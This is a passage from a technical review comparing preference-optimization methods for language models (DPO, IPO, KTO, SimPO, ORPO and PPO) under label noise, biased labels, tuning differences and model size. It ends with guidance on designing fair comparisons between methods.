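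Experiments with language models give mixed support. IPO beats DPO in eleven of Wang and colleagues' twelve cells. When they trained on UltraFeedback without flipping any labels, IPO scored 72.7% to DPO's 65.4% with Llama 3.1 8B, and 57.8% to 56.3% with Qwen 3 8B. But DPO beat IPO on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 in all four of Meng and colleagues' settings, which used UltraFeedback prompts, and also in the film-review experiment. None of these studies varied the number of labels per pair. A direct test would train both methods on the same pairs, once with one label per pair and once with the majority vote or the full set of votes from several annotators.

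IPO's target can also be too low. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* proves that a policy can reach zero IPO loss and still prefer the rejected response. For example, if the reference model's margin is −10 and the target is an increase of 5, the trained policy's margin is −5. The limit that protects against a wrong label also prevents a correct label from reversing a strong initial preference for the rejected response. Such a preference is more likely when another model wrote the responses.

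### KTO and unpaired examples

KTO trains on single responses, so it can directly use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes that an app collects. The developer can also weight good and bad examples differently, using the factor $w(y)$ in the version of the loss given in *Relative Preference Optimization* (2024). If 1,000 answers have a thumbs-up and 10,000 answers to other prompts have a thumbs-down, DPO has no pairs to train on, but KTO can use all 11,000 answers and give each good one ten times the weight of each bad one.

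Ethayarajh and colleagues tested this kind of imbalance by discarding desirable examples. With Llama 7B, KTO still outperformed DPO after they discarded up to 90% of these examples and reweighted the rest. In another test, they trained Mistral 7B on OpenAssistant conversations. KTO had a win rate of 63.1% using only one response per prompt, which removed 72% of the data, while DPO had a win rate of 60.0% using the pairs. Each win rate has a margin of error of nearly four points, so the result supports the conclusion that KTO performed about as well as DPO on less data, but not that it was better.

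The KTO paper's argument about label noise is theoretical. Suppose 60% of labels favour response A and 40% favour B, but the reference model gives B the higher log-probability by 5. With $\beta = 0.1$, DPO's best policy shifts the difference by about 4 towards A, so it still favours B. KTO's best policy, with equal weights on good and bad examples, always chooses A. This helps if the 40% are mistakes, but it ignores a large minority if they reflect a real difference of opinion.

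Like UDPO, KTO gives little weight to examples far from its baseline, so it should learn less from wrong labels that the policy strongly contradicts. None of the flipped-label experiments above includes KTO, so its advantage under random noise remains a prediction. Splitting pairs into single examples can also add noise, because good answers that lost to better ones then count as undesirable.

A comparison can fairly give KTO data that DPO can't use if the claim is about the whole method. A company with mostly unpaired votes, for example, wants to know which method makes the best use of all its data. To claim that KTO's loss is better, researchers would have to train both methods on the same pairs. Running KTO with and without the extra data would separate the effect of the loss from the effect of the data. A further run could use the unpaired good answers for SFT before DPO.

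### Errors that favour one kind of response

Conservative and robust DPO both assume that every label is equally likely to be wrong. Annotators who favour long answers break this assumption, because their errors all favour the longer response. If they always choose the longer response, every label is wrong on pairs where that response is worse, and there are no correct labels to cancel the errors. For the worked pair above, the push towards the worse response is then 0.73 under DPO, 0.53 under conservative DPO and 1.06 under robust DPO. Robust DPO is therefore the most harmful of the three here, although its correction worked perfectly for random errors.

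Afzali, Afsharrad and colleagues (2025), in *One Goal, Many Challenges*, trained Llama 2 7B on versions of UltraFeedback in which a set share of the labels favoured much longer responses. GPT-4 compared each trained model's answers to 150 prompts with the SFT model's answers. The table gives win rates and average response lengths in tokens.

| Method | 30% biased: win rate, length | 50% biased: win rate, length |
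|---|---|---|
| DPO | 36.2%, 407 | 35.5%, 418 |
| IPO | 45.2%, 372 | 43.3%, 426 |
| Conservative DPO | 33.5%, 366 | 29.4%, 361 |
| Robust DPO | 57.0%, 450 | 58.3%, 472 |
| CNRPO | 48.9%, 363 | 46.2%, 352 |

As predicted, robust DPO produced the longest answers at both levels, and conservative DPO produced shorter ones than DPO. But robust DPO also had the highest win rate, so whether it handled the biased labels best or worst depends on whether it is judged by win rate or length. GPT-4's bias toward long answers may explain part of the high win rate, which isn't adjusted for length. Some of the labels may also have been right, because a much longer response can be the better one.

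CNRPO, the paper's own method, first learns the bias from a small dataset where that bias is especially strong. It ties the bias to a special marker in the prompt, then trains the policy away from what the model does when the marker is present. The developer must know which bias to look for and have examples of it.

In another test, Afzali and colleagues flipped labels so that harmful responses were marked as preferred. A reward model then scored the trained models' harmfulness, with lower scores meaning less harm.

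| Biased labels | DPO | Robust DPO | Conservative DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.51 | 3.38 | 3.76 |
| 10% | 3.64 | 3.60 | 3.21 |
| 15% | 3.67 | 3.96 | 3.28 |

As the bias grows, robust DPO goes from slightly better than DPO to worse, and conservative DPO does the opposite. The ranking at 15% matches what the mechanism predicts, but the differences are small and have no error estimates.

Label errors can be more common on some pairs than on others without favouring one kind of response. Wang and colleagues flipped more labels on pairs whose responses had similar reward scores, where a real annotator would be more likely to make a mistake. With Qwen on HH-RLHF and 40% of labels flipped, robust DPO led DPO by 7.3 points, compared with 9.9 when the flips were uniform. The order of DPO, robust DPO and UDPO stayed the same.

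Poor responses are a separate fault from wrong labels. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) added low-quality text to the SFT stage and left the preference pairs unchanged. DPO then earned less reward at the same KL divergence from the reference model, up to a divergence of about 10. Researchers who flip labels and then run SFT on the "chosen" responses would introduce both faults, so they should finalize the SFT model before flipping labels.

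An overall error rate doesn't show whether the errors are random or biased. If the longer response is better in half the pairs and the shorter one in the other half, a 20% error rate could mean that 20% of labels are wrong in both groups, or that none are wrong in the first and 40% are wrong in the second. Carefully relabelling a few hundred pairs and comparing the error rates in the two groups would distinguish these cases before anyone chooses a correction.

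## Ruling out tuning, training stage and model size

On the same preference pairs, ORPO can trail DPO by nearly nine points or lead it slightly, depending on how it combines SFT with preference training. Software bugs, tuning, model size and the rule for extracting an answer from the model's output can also change how the algorithms rank. When two papers use different datasets and reach opposite rankings, any of these factors could be the cause.

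### Different code under one name

Hugging Face added an IPO loss to its training library, TRL, in version 0.7.5 (release notes titled *IPO & KTO & cDPO loss, DPOTrainer enhancements, automatic tags for xxxTrainer*) and corrected it in version 0.7.11. The notes for the later version, *DPO important fixes*, mention consistent results in new experiments but give no scores from before and after the correction. Argilla's *RLHF and alternatives*, a series of explanatory posts, told readers to install TRL's development version for IPO because of "a discrepancy". A comparison that used an affected version may have ranked a faulty loss, and a later paper with another dataset could reverse its result simply by using newer software.

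Small differences in code can have large effects, such as whether IPO sums or averages log-ratios over tokens. With $\tau = 0.1$ and two 300-token responses, the summed loss reaches its target of 5 once the average log-ratios per token differ by 0.017. The averaged loss needs a difference 300 times as large (5), which the policy will probably never reach. The summed loss therefore stops widening the margin early, while the averaged loss keeps widening it on nearly every pair.

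### The best settings change with the dataset

Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that before DPO caught on, people had to find the right settings, including "surprisingly low learning rates". Researchers who trained DPO at the usual rates for SFT could easily have concluded that the method was poor.

The best $\beta$ also depends on the dataset. With the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model, Gorbatovski and colleagues got their best DPO results at $\beta = 0.05$ on TL;DR and 0.01 on UltraFeedback. The difference was much larger for aligned supervised fine-tuning (ASFT), which uses the same odds as ORPO but evaluates each response separately. Its best values were 0.001 on TL;DR and 0.2 on UltraFeedback.

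ASFT originally had no $\beta$, which is equivalent to fixing it at 1. On TL;DR, a summarisation dataset, tuning $\beta$ raised ASFT's win rate by 43 points to 87.2%, compared with 91.2% for DPO. On UltraFeedback with an 8-billion-parameter model, tuning $\beta$ improved ASFT by only 8 points. Without tuning, ASFT would have been nearly 50 points behind DPO on TL;DR and would have seemed very poorly suited to summarisation data, even though most of that gap came from leaving $\beta$ at 1.

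Rankings can also depend on how thoroughly people tune each method. In *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained Phi-3 Medium on SafeRLHF with DPO, length-normalised DPO and SimPO. They tried many combinations of hyperparameters and scored the results with a separate reward model on prompts from HH-RLHF. At their best settings, the three methods had average scores within about 0.05 of each other, and DPO won 47.5% of its comparisons with SimPO. When they compared each method's 75th-percentile run instead, DPO won 44.3%.

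So DPO and SimPO were nearly tied after a full search, but SimPO was the safer choice for someone who could try only a few settings. Comparing best runs also gave SimPO a slight advantage, because it had 24 combinations of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ while DPO had five values of $\beta$. The best of more tries tends to be higher even when two methods are equally good. The 75th percentile doesn't have this problem. Ahrabian and colleagues used roughly 86,000 GPU-hours, so few research groups could repeat the search on a second dataset.

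### Eight losses with the same search

Gorbatovski and colleagues tried to remove these differences by testing eight losses in the same pipeline. Four are pairwise (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO) and four are pointwise (ASFT, APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO). Pointwise losses push each response's own score up or down, although Cal-DPO also keeps a pairwise term.

ORPO and ASFT normally combine SFT and preference training in one loss. To match the other methods, Gorbatovski's team removed the SFT term from the loss, ran SFT as a separate stage first, and added a parameter $\beta$. The table shows how ORPO's results changed even before they tuned $\beta$. All four runs used Llama 3.1 8B and UltraFeedback.

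| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| ORPO from the pretrained model, with its SFT term | 14.8 | 8.4 |
| ORPO after SFT, with its SFT term | 13.4 | 7.7 |
| ORPO after SFT, without its SFT term | 24.1 | 15.3 |
| DPO after SFT | 23.4 | 17.5 |

A separate SFT stage didn't help ORPO while the loss still contained an SFT term. Removing that term added more than 10 points on AlpacaEval 2. The preference data stayed the same, so the gain reflects a difference in training stage. If the two versions of ORPO appeared in papers with different datasets, a reader could easily mistake the gain for a data effect.

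The main comparison covered at least six values of $\beta$ for each loss and usually three or four learning rates, but only one learning rate for SimPO on the 8-billion-parameter model. All the experiments took about 651 GPU-days in total. The table gives, for TL;DR, win rates against reference summaries; for UltraFeedback, length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2; and for mathematics, average accuracy on six benchmarks.

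| Loss | TL;DR, Llama 3B | UltraFeedback, Llama 3B | UltraFeedback, Llama 8B | Mathematics, Qwen 7B | Mathematics, Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO (pairwise) | 91.2 | 11.4 | 26.8 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| IPO (pairwise) | 91.4 | 11.2 | 28.2 | 30.0 | 32.3 |
| SimPO (pairwise) | 91.6 | 10.6 | 27.7 | 28.9 | 31.5 |
| ORPO (pairwise) | 90.2 | 10.7 | 28.3 | 29.7 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero (pointwise) | 92.6 | 10.4 | 23.2 | 28.4 | 30.8 |
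| NCA (pointwise) | 91.8 | 10.3 | 23.2 | 28.6 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO (pointwise) | 91.4 | 10.6 | 23.2 | 29.4 | 31.0 |
| ASFT (pointwise) | 87.2 | 10.6 | 20.8 | 29.0 | 30.8 |

On the 3-billion-parameter model, the losses rank differently on TL;DR and UltraFeedback, but no pair switches order with gaps larger than sampling error on both datasets. For example, DPO trails APO-Zero by 1.4 points on one dataset and leads it by 1.1 on the other, and both gaps are too small to mean much. This is some of the best evidence that careful tuning removes apparent reversals, though it covers only two datasets and a small model.

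On the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, every pairwise loss beats every pointwise one, by an average of 5.1 points of length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2. The same is true on raw AlpacaEval 2 scores and Arena-Hard, and for Mistral 7B on all three measures. On the smaller Llama model, the average lead in length-controlled win rate is 0.5 points. Pairwise losses still have a small but consistent lead on the other two measures, and MT-Bench shows no difference.

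To check whether the separation could be due to chance, Gorbatovski and colleagues considered all 70 ways to divide eight losses into two groups of four. On the larger Llama model, the pairwise–pointwise split gave the biggest difference, so $p = 1/70$, or 0.014, the lowest value this test can give. The separation remained when they averaged each loss's three best settings instead of using only the best one.

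In mathematics, where a program checks the answers, the two groups overlap at 7 billion parameters and separate at 14 billion. The cleanest comparisons are between methods that score each response the same way and differ only in whether the loss compares the two scores. For example, ORPO and ASFT both score responses by their odds, and ORPO, which compares the two scores, leads by 7.4 points on UltraFeedback with the larger Llama model. With the scores from AlphaPO and f-DPO, the pairwise version leads by 2.4 and 0.9 points respectively at 14 billion parameters, but by only 0.2 and 0.3 at 7 billion.

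The amount of SFT can also reverse a ranking. Gorbatovski's team trained the larger Llama model on between 1% and 100% of UltraChat, a set of about 208,000 conversations, and then on the same preference pairs. ASFT beat ORPO and SimPO after SFT on 3% of UltraChat but came last after SFT on all of it. The team had tuned every loss for the full amount of SFT, so retuning might have changed the result at 3%. With 10% of the SFT data, most methods reached at least 95% of the score they got with all of it, which suggests that this problem mainly affects comparisons that start from a model with very little SFT.

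### Prompt-level bias

Gorbatovski and colleagues explain the pairwise advantage by a property of the data. A trained model's scores may be higher for one prompt than for another, whichever response it scores. They call the average score for a prompt its bias. A pairwise loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so raising both by the same amount has no effect:

$$\ell_{\text{pair}} = -\log\sigma(r_w - r_l), \qquad \ell_{\text{point}} = -\log\sigma(r_w) - \log\sigma(-r_l)$$

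Here $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. Suppose they are 3 and 1, so the model already orders the pair correctly but scores both responses highly. Lowering both by 2 leaves the order and the gap unchanged.

| Scores, chosen / rejected | Pairwise loss | Pointwise loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 / 1 | 0.13 | 1.36 |
| 1 / −1 | 0.13 | 0.63 |

The pointwise loss falls by more than half even though the model has learned nothing new about which response is better. According to the explanation, a model trained this way uses part of its limited capacity to remove bias, which leaves less for the pairs it still gets wrong. A very small model can't do much of either, so both kinds of loss perform similarly. A model that is large for its task can do both, so the difference in performance should be greatest at sizes in between.

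If this is right, the pairwise advantage is partly a dataset effect. It should grow when average scores differ more between prompts, even if length gaps, sources and label errors stay the same. KTO should also do worse in that case, because its baseline estimates overall drift and doesn't adjust to each prompt. The study didn't include KTO.

The main support comes from a simulation with tiny neural networks. Each prompt and each response was a single number, and in the biased version Gorbatovski's team added 0.9 to both response numbers for half of the prompts. Without the bias, networks trained with pairwise and pointwise losses were equally accurate. With the bias, the two losses gave different accuracy in networks with three hidden units, but not in those with more than four. The results are averaged over 1,000 repetitions, so the pattern is reliable for these networks.

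Whether the same thing happens in language models is much less certain. The comparison between a model with three hidden units and an 8-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback relies on their results having the same shape, and nobody measured capacity or task difficulty separately. The simulation also puts the bias into the responses from the start, whereas with a log-ratio score, as in APO-Zero and NCA, every score starts at zero, so any bias has to develop during training.

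The real models provide one indirect check. Gorbatovski's team measured how much of the variation in a trained model's scores lay between prompts, using the intraclass correlation

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{2\,\text{Var}(\bar r_x)}{\text{Var}(r)} - 1$$

where $\bar r_x$ is the average of the two scores for prompt $x$. If two prompts have the scores (3, 1) and (−1, −3), the ICC is 0.6. If both have (1, −1), it is −1. On the larger Llama model, pairwise losses left a higher ICC, as predicted. On the smaller one, the results were mixed for both datasets. A direct test would train the same model on versions of one dataset with more and less prompt-level bias. Without it, the explanation is plausible but unproven, and the finding that pairwise losses often win is much better supported than the reason for it.

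### SimPO and model size

In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) reports a ranking reversal that seems to depend on model size alone. Li completed about 240 training runs with Qwen 2.5 Instruct models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, mostly on GSM8K math problems. SimPO was the worst of the five offline methods at 1.5 billion parameters and the best at 7 billion.

Li also compared DPO with 19 other methods at 1.5 billion parameters, using five runs of each. None was significantly better than DPO after a correction for multiple comparisons, and SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points. The lack of significant winners is weak evidence that the methods are equal, because accuracy varied between runs. DPO's had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so a method that varied as much would have needed a lead of about 6 points to be significant after the correction. ORPO's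 lead of 4.1 points was too small, but would be a useful gain if it were real.

The reversal with model size depends heavily on the scoring method. Strict scoring accepts an answer only in the required format, while flexible scoring takes a number from anywhere in the output. The table gives the strict score first, then the flexible score. The trained models' scores at the two smaller sizes predate Li's fix for a bug that made runs with different random seeds identical.

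| Method | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 31.2 / – | 10.7 / 62.9 | 75.8 / – |
| SFT | 54.7 / 55.6 | 18.0 / 44.3 | 76.4 / 80.3 |
| DPO | 51.2 / 49.8 | 16.5 / 42.9 | 83.9 / 85.0 |
| IPO | 52.4 / 52.3 | – | 81.4 / 83.1 |
| KTO | 51.7 / 51.2 | – | 80.2 / 82.5 |
| SimPO | 43.4 / 43.1 | 6.9 / 40.6 | 85.8 / 81.0 |

Under flexible scoring, SimPO is fourth of the five at 7 billion parameters, and DPO beats it at every size shown. But flexible scoring may be unfair to SimPO. The evaluation software normally takes the last number in the output as the answer, so a model that writes the correct answer and then continues with other numbers loses credit. If each model is given the higher of its strict and flexible scores, SimPO leads DPO by only 0.8 points at 7 billion, well within sampling error. Even its 2.0-point lead under strict scoring is less than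 two standard errors. SimPO clearly catches up with DPO in these runs but may not overtake it.

SFT's fall from first place to last is more robust. SFT beats DPO by 5.8 points at 1.5 billion parameters and loses to it by 4.7 points at 7 billion under flexible scoring. Each gap is about three standard errors.

The 3-billion-parameter results are weak evidence of how the algorithms affect mathematical ability. Before training, that model could solve most of the problems, but only 10.7% of its answers were both correct and in the required format. Under strict scoring, which requires that format, SFT and DPO appear to help, but under flexible scoring every trained model scores about 20 points below the untrained one. Li also changed the prompt with model size, giving no worked examples at 0.5 billion parameters and eight at 1.5 and 7 billion, and does not state the number at 3 billion. Worked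 examples show a model the required format, so the prompt could greatly affect the strict score.

Li argues that size caused the reversal, but the 7-billion-parameter runs used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, while the main runs on smaller models updated the whole model. To rule out LoRA as the cause, Li compared it with full training at 3 billion parameters and found little difference. This check is an important step in the argument, but it relied on strict scores that were close to zero, with most answers failing on format, which weakens it. Li also lacked the resources for full training at 7 billion.

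The preference data may also have changed with model size. The pairs came from "model self-play" on GSM8K's training problems, but it is unclear which model generated them. If each model generated its own, the 7-billion-parameter model trained on pairs from a model much better at math than the 1.5-billion-parameter one. If one model generated them all, the responses were on-policy for at most one size.

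SimPO's settings are probably the biggest problem. Li used $\beta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$ at every size, while Ahrabian searched $\beta$ from 1.0 to 2.5. When the chosen response's average log-probability is already 1 higher than the rejected one's, so that a typical token is 2.7 times as likely, Li's settings give the pair a weight of 0.60, compared with 0.62 when there is no lead. With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, the same lead reduces the weight from 0.73 to 0.27. Li's version of SimPO therefore keeps pushing almost equally hard on pairs that the policy has already learned. LoRA may limit the damage, which would also help to explain the recovery at 7 billion parameters.

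Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned SimPO for mathematics on the same family of Qwen models and got their best results with $\beta = 20$, the highest value they tried and 200 times Li's. The tuned SimPO trailed DPO by 1.3 points at both 7 and 14 billion parameters. Their models, training problems and benchmarks differed from Li's, but this result makes it less plausible that SimPO naturally overtakes DPO as models grow.

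Li also describes a reversal in rankings between GSM8K and MATH, a harder benchmark. At 1.5 billion parameters, SimPO rises from last on GSM8K to second on MATH. But five methods scored within 0.54 points of each other on MATH, and the sampling error of a single score is about 0.6, so the order on MATH is uninformative.

### Algorithms compared across several datasets

Even large studies can leave it unclear why algorithm rankings reverse. In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) completed more than 3,500 training runs with 17 algorithms and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. They gave each algorithm a similar search budget, usually three values for each of three settings. Their version of DPO was online, meaning it collected new preferences during training, so its results may not apply to DPO on a fixed dataset.

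On TL;DR, IPO beat the SFT model in 66% of comparisons and DPO did so in 62%. On HH-RLHF, IPO won 48% and DPO 67%. The dataset, or something that changed with it, greatly affected the gap between the methods, but IPO may never have been ahead. The win rates come from 200 prompts, so IPO's 4-point lead on TL;DR is less than one standard error, and a larger judge scored both methods at 69% there. DPO's lead on HH-RLHF is nearly four standard errors and appears with both judges.

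Several other things did change. Spangher and colleagues started each task from an SFT model trained specifically for it. To narrow down the runs, they combined reward with ROUGE-LSum, which measures how much a text overlaps with a reference, and they warn that some models earned high rewards by repeating the same output. The best settings they list for HH-RLHF give IPO a learning rate ten times as high as DPO's, which could explain IPO's poor result there. Judging IPO's other existing runs would test this without any new training.

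In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) kept more of the setup constant. They trained the same 13-billion-parameter model, Tulu 2, separately with DPO and PPO on five datasets, and averaged the results over six kinds of ability.

| Dataset | DPO | PPO | PPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 54.7 | 55.9 | 1.2 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | 0.1 |
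| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 1.2 |

PPO led on all five, by 0.7 points on average, while changing the dataset moved DPO's score by up to 6.3 points. Across 14 datasets, DPO's average ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. More than half of that range comes from safety scores, which fell sharply after training on votes from Chatbot Arena. A range over 14 datasets also tends to be larger than an average difference between two algorithms. But just switching UltraFeedback's labels from the overall score to the average of its separate ratings raised DPO's result by 0.7 points, as much as the average gain from switching to PPO.

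The average hides some changes in which algorithm scores higher. DPO scored 2 to 8 points higher than PPO on truthfulness with four of the datasets, but PPO scored 2.2 points higher with UltraFeedback. On coding, PPO always led, by 0.5 to 6.6 points. PPO's results also depend on its reward model, which DPO doesn't have. When Ivison and colleagues replaced a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one, PPO's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 53% to 58%. The order of the algorithms could therefore reverse between two datasets because PPO had a better reward model for one of them. It could also reverse because the starting model suited one dataset's responses better.

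### An order for the checks

1. **Code.** Find the software version and check whether each loss sums or averages log-probabilities. Set aside any result from a version with a known error in one of the losses.
2. **Tuning budget.** Count the settings tried for each method on each dataset, and see whether the best one lies at the edge of its range. Retune both methods on both datasets before believing a reversal.
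3. **Starting model.** Use the same checkpoint, with the same SFT, for every run. If a method has its own SFT term, test it with and without that term.
4. **Size.** Compare methods at one size, with the same choice of LoRA or full training. For a claim about size, keep the preference pairs fixed or report who wrote them.
5. **Answer format.** Rescore the saved outputs under a strict rule and a flexible one, then read some of the answers on which the rules disagree.
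6. **Data.** If the reversal is still there, change one property of the preference pairs at a time.

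## Designing a comparison that supports a claim about algorithms

An experiment that isolates the effect of a dataset property has to show that the gap between two methods changes when that property changes. On a benchmark with 805 questions, the change in the gap usually has to exceed about six points to be distinguishable from sampling error. Most of the effort goes into making sure that nothing else changes along with the property.

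### Write down the claim

The claim should specify whether it concerns a loss or a whole method, because only a claim about a loss requires every method to train on the same pairs. It should also specify the data it covers. An example is "With an 8-billion-parameter model and general chat prompts, averaging over tokens helps DPO more when the chosen responses are much longer than the rejected ones." A result could contradict this claim because the claim names the methods, the property and the direction of the effect. It's best to pick the main benchmark at the same stage, before anyone has seen which one gives the clearest result.

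Sometimes no existing dataset suits both methods. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) wanted to compare Bradley–Terry reward models, which learn from preferences, with regression reward models, which learn to predict numerical ratings. For a fair comparison, they required that both learn from the same prompts and responses, that each get labels collected in its own format, and that the labels be good enough that noise doesn't hide the difference. So they collected preferences for responses that already had ratings. Converting the ratings into preferences would have lost information, because annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings.

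The best versions of the two approaches nearly tied on RewardBench, with 93.0 for regression and 92.7 for Bradley–Terry. The standard Bradley–Terry loss scored 91.5, and regression on all five rated attributes scored 92.4. Regression could lead by 1.5 points or trail by 0.3 depending on the versions compared, so the claim also has to include the versions.

The same paper then compared trained policies. On AlpacaEval 2, standard DPO had a length-controlled win rate of 40.4%, PPO 43.8%, and REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement-learning algorithm, 57.6%. The algorithms' training data no longer matched, because PPO and REINFORCE learned from the policy's own responses, scored by a strong reward model. REINFORCE's 17-point lead over DPO is far beyond sampling error, but it supports a claim about the whole method, not its loss. PPO's lead over DPO is only about 1.4 standard errors.

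### Choose the property to vary

The best property to vary is one that affects the losses differently and also differs between real datasets. The length gap is a good choice for comparing DPO with length-normalised DPO, because only DPO's margin has a part that depends on that gap. Two levels of the property are enough to detect an effect, and a third shows whether the effect grows steadily.

Every method has to be run at every level of the dataset property being varied. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) does this for reward models, comparing two losses on two datasets at different levels of annotation quality.

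A placebo split is also worth the extra runs. This means dividing one subset in half at random and running the whole comparison on each half. The true effect of a random split is zero, so any difference between the two results shows how much variation seeds, tuning and chance can produce on their own.

### Four ways to build the subsets

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 pairs, of which 30% have factual prompts. The chosen response is shorter in only 2,000 pairs, and 70% of those have factual prompts. Splitting the data by length gap alone would therefore also change the mix of prompts. The table shows four ways to avoid this.

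| Approach | Pairs per subset | Factual prompts | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | Up to 2,000 | 70% | The result describes an unusual mix of prompts |
| Stratified sampling | 857 | 30% | Few pairs remain |
| Reweighting | 2,000, worth about 1,135 | 30% after weighting | Weights affect each loss differently |
| Generating new responses | Up to 10,000 | 30% | New text can differ in style, facts and author |

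Matching takes each preference pair with a shorter chosen response and finds another pair with a longer one, the same type of prompt, a similar score margin and the same source models. Pairs without a close match drop out, so matching on more properties leaves fewer pairs. The comparison is fair, but most of the remaining pairs have factual prompts, which are a minority of the original data.

Stratifying divides the data into groups by prompt type. Each group then contributes the same number of pairs to both subsets, in proportion to its share of the original data. Only 600 non-factual pairs have shorter chosen responses, which limits each subset to 857 pairs. Alternatively, running a separate experiment in each group shows whether the effect differs between factual and other prompts, but doubles the number of training runs.

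Reweighting keeps all 2,000 pairs and multiplies the loss on each factual pair by 0.43 and on each of the others by 2.33. The usual formula for effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, gives about 1,135, because the heavily weighted pairs count for much more than the rest. Reweighting takes little compute, but it's a poor choice for comparing losses. IPO has the same target margin for a pair whatever its weight, so the weights matter only when pairs conflict or training stops early. DPO has no such target, and its gradient weights also change during training. The same weights could therefore shift the effective data mix by different amounts for the two methods.

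Generating new responses is the only approach that can keep every prompt. For each prompt, one model could write a short and a long version of a good answer, and a short and a long version of a worse one. One subset would pair the long good answer with the short worse one, and the other would pair the short good answer with the long worse one. Both subsets would then have the same prompts, author and intended quality. This approach requires generating the responses and checking them, since a shortened answer may have lost something useful.

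Carelessly generated rejected responses can differ from the chosen ones in several ways at once. For one dataset in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), GPT-4o mini made rejected responses by stripping numbers, dates and section references from the chosen ones, which also shortened them from roughly 200 words to fewer than 100. A model trained on these pairs could learn from the difference in length, style or factual detail, and the paper acknowledges that style and factual content are confounded. Another of its datasets is much less confounded because each rejected response calls a randomly chosen wrong tool but has the same arguments and about the same length as the chosen one.

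New responses may also be better or worse overall. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on an open family of language models, describes regenerating the responses and labels for the prompts in three existing datasets. DPO did better with the new versions. Regenerating only one of two subsets would have changed its quality too.

### Fixing one property can disturb others

Suppose a judge's score equals an answer's true quality plus one point for every 100 tokens. Two pairs have a score margin of 2. In one, the chosen response is 100 tokens longer, so its true advantage is 1. In the other, it's 100 tokens shorter, so its true advantage is 3. Matching subsets with longer and shorter chosen responses on score margin would therefore make their true quality gaps unequal. If DPO then did better on the pairs with shorter chosen responses, their larger quality gaps might be the reason. Scores from a second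 judge without the same bias would help reveal this mismatch.

Changing the labels can also change the length preference. Geng and colleagues found that relabelling their responses with GPT-4o, instead of always choosing the larger model's response, produced a model that gave answers about 200 characters longer. An experiment that swapped labellers to vary label quality would have varied length too.

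Chosen and rejected responses of equal length can still differ in style. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) examined pairs in which one model wrote every chosen response and another wrote every rejected one. Even without length as a feature, simple markers such as bold text and hash signs distinguished the two models' outputs. The paper links this shortcut to poor results after DPO.

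A balance check can catch some of these problems before training. Researchers can first compare the subsets' means on each property that should be equal. A difference of more than 0.1 standard deviations usually deserves attention. They can then train a simple classifier to predict which subset a pair came from, without giving it the property being varied or anything that directly reveals that property. If the classifier does clearly better than guessing, the subsets also differ in some other way.

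Removing a property can also make a comparison uninformative. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on another open model family, describes using a length-normalised loss and limiting the length gap within pairs. Doing both makes sense for developers who want a good model, but in a comparison of losses, limiting the gap would remove much of the problem that length normalisation corrects. A tie between normalised and unnormalised losses on those pairs wouldn't show that they also tie on the original data.

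### Tune every method on every subset

A small experiment in *Tulu 3* shows why tuning on the first subset alone isn't enough. The experiment used DPO to train a 70-billion-parameter model on two mixtures of preference data at several learning rates.

| Learning rate | Mixture 1 | Mixture 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 72.74 | 71.14 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 71.17 | 74.35 |

Both rows are the same algorithm, but if they were labelled "method A" and "method B", they would look like a ranking reversal, with A leading by 1.6 points on the first mixture and trailing by 3.2 on the second. Tuning each method on one dataset and reusing the settings on another can produce a reversal like this. Djuhera and colleagues kept each model's settings fixed across datasets, which was reasonable for their question about data but would be risky in a comparison of losses.

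Giving every method the same settings isn't fair either. Lu and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$ for DPO and most of its variants, but SimPO collapsed with that value and three epochs of training, so they gave it $\beta = 2.5$ and one epoch. A comparison should instead try the same number of settings for each method on each subset, spread over a sensible range for that method. These settings should include the amount of training. The Olmo 3 developers swept dataset size along with learning rate because stopping early mattered for preference training.

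If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of six runs will be about 1.9 points above average and the best of two about 0.8. Choosing settings on separate validation prompts and then retraining with new seeds removes this inflation.

"Equal budgets" can also mean equal compute, which gives a very different comparison. In *Tulu 3*, a PPO run took about 28 hours on two machines and a DPO run about 4 hours on one, so the compute for one PPO run would have been enough to try about 14 settings of DPO. Either definition is defensible, but readers need to know which one applies.

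### Test whether the gap changes

The numbers below are invented win rates from a benchmark with 805 questions.

| | Chosen longer | Equal lengths |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 27 | 22 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 24 | 26 |
| DPO's lead | 3 | −4 |

The interaction is the change in the lead, $3 - (-4) = 7$ points. To judge it, start with the standard error of a single score. At a win rate near 25%, this is

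$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{805}} \approx 0.015$$

or about 1.5 points. If the four scores were independent, their variances would add, so the interaction would have a standard error of $\sqrt{4} \times 1.5$, or about 3. By the usual rule of two standard errors, it must exceed about 6 points. An interaction of 7 passes, but only just.

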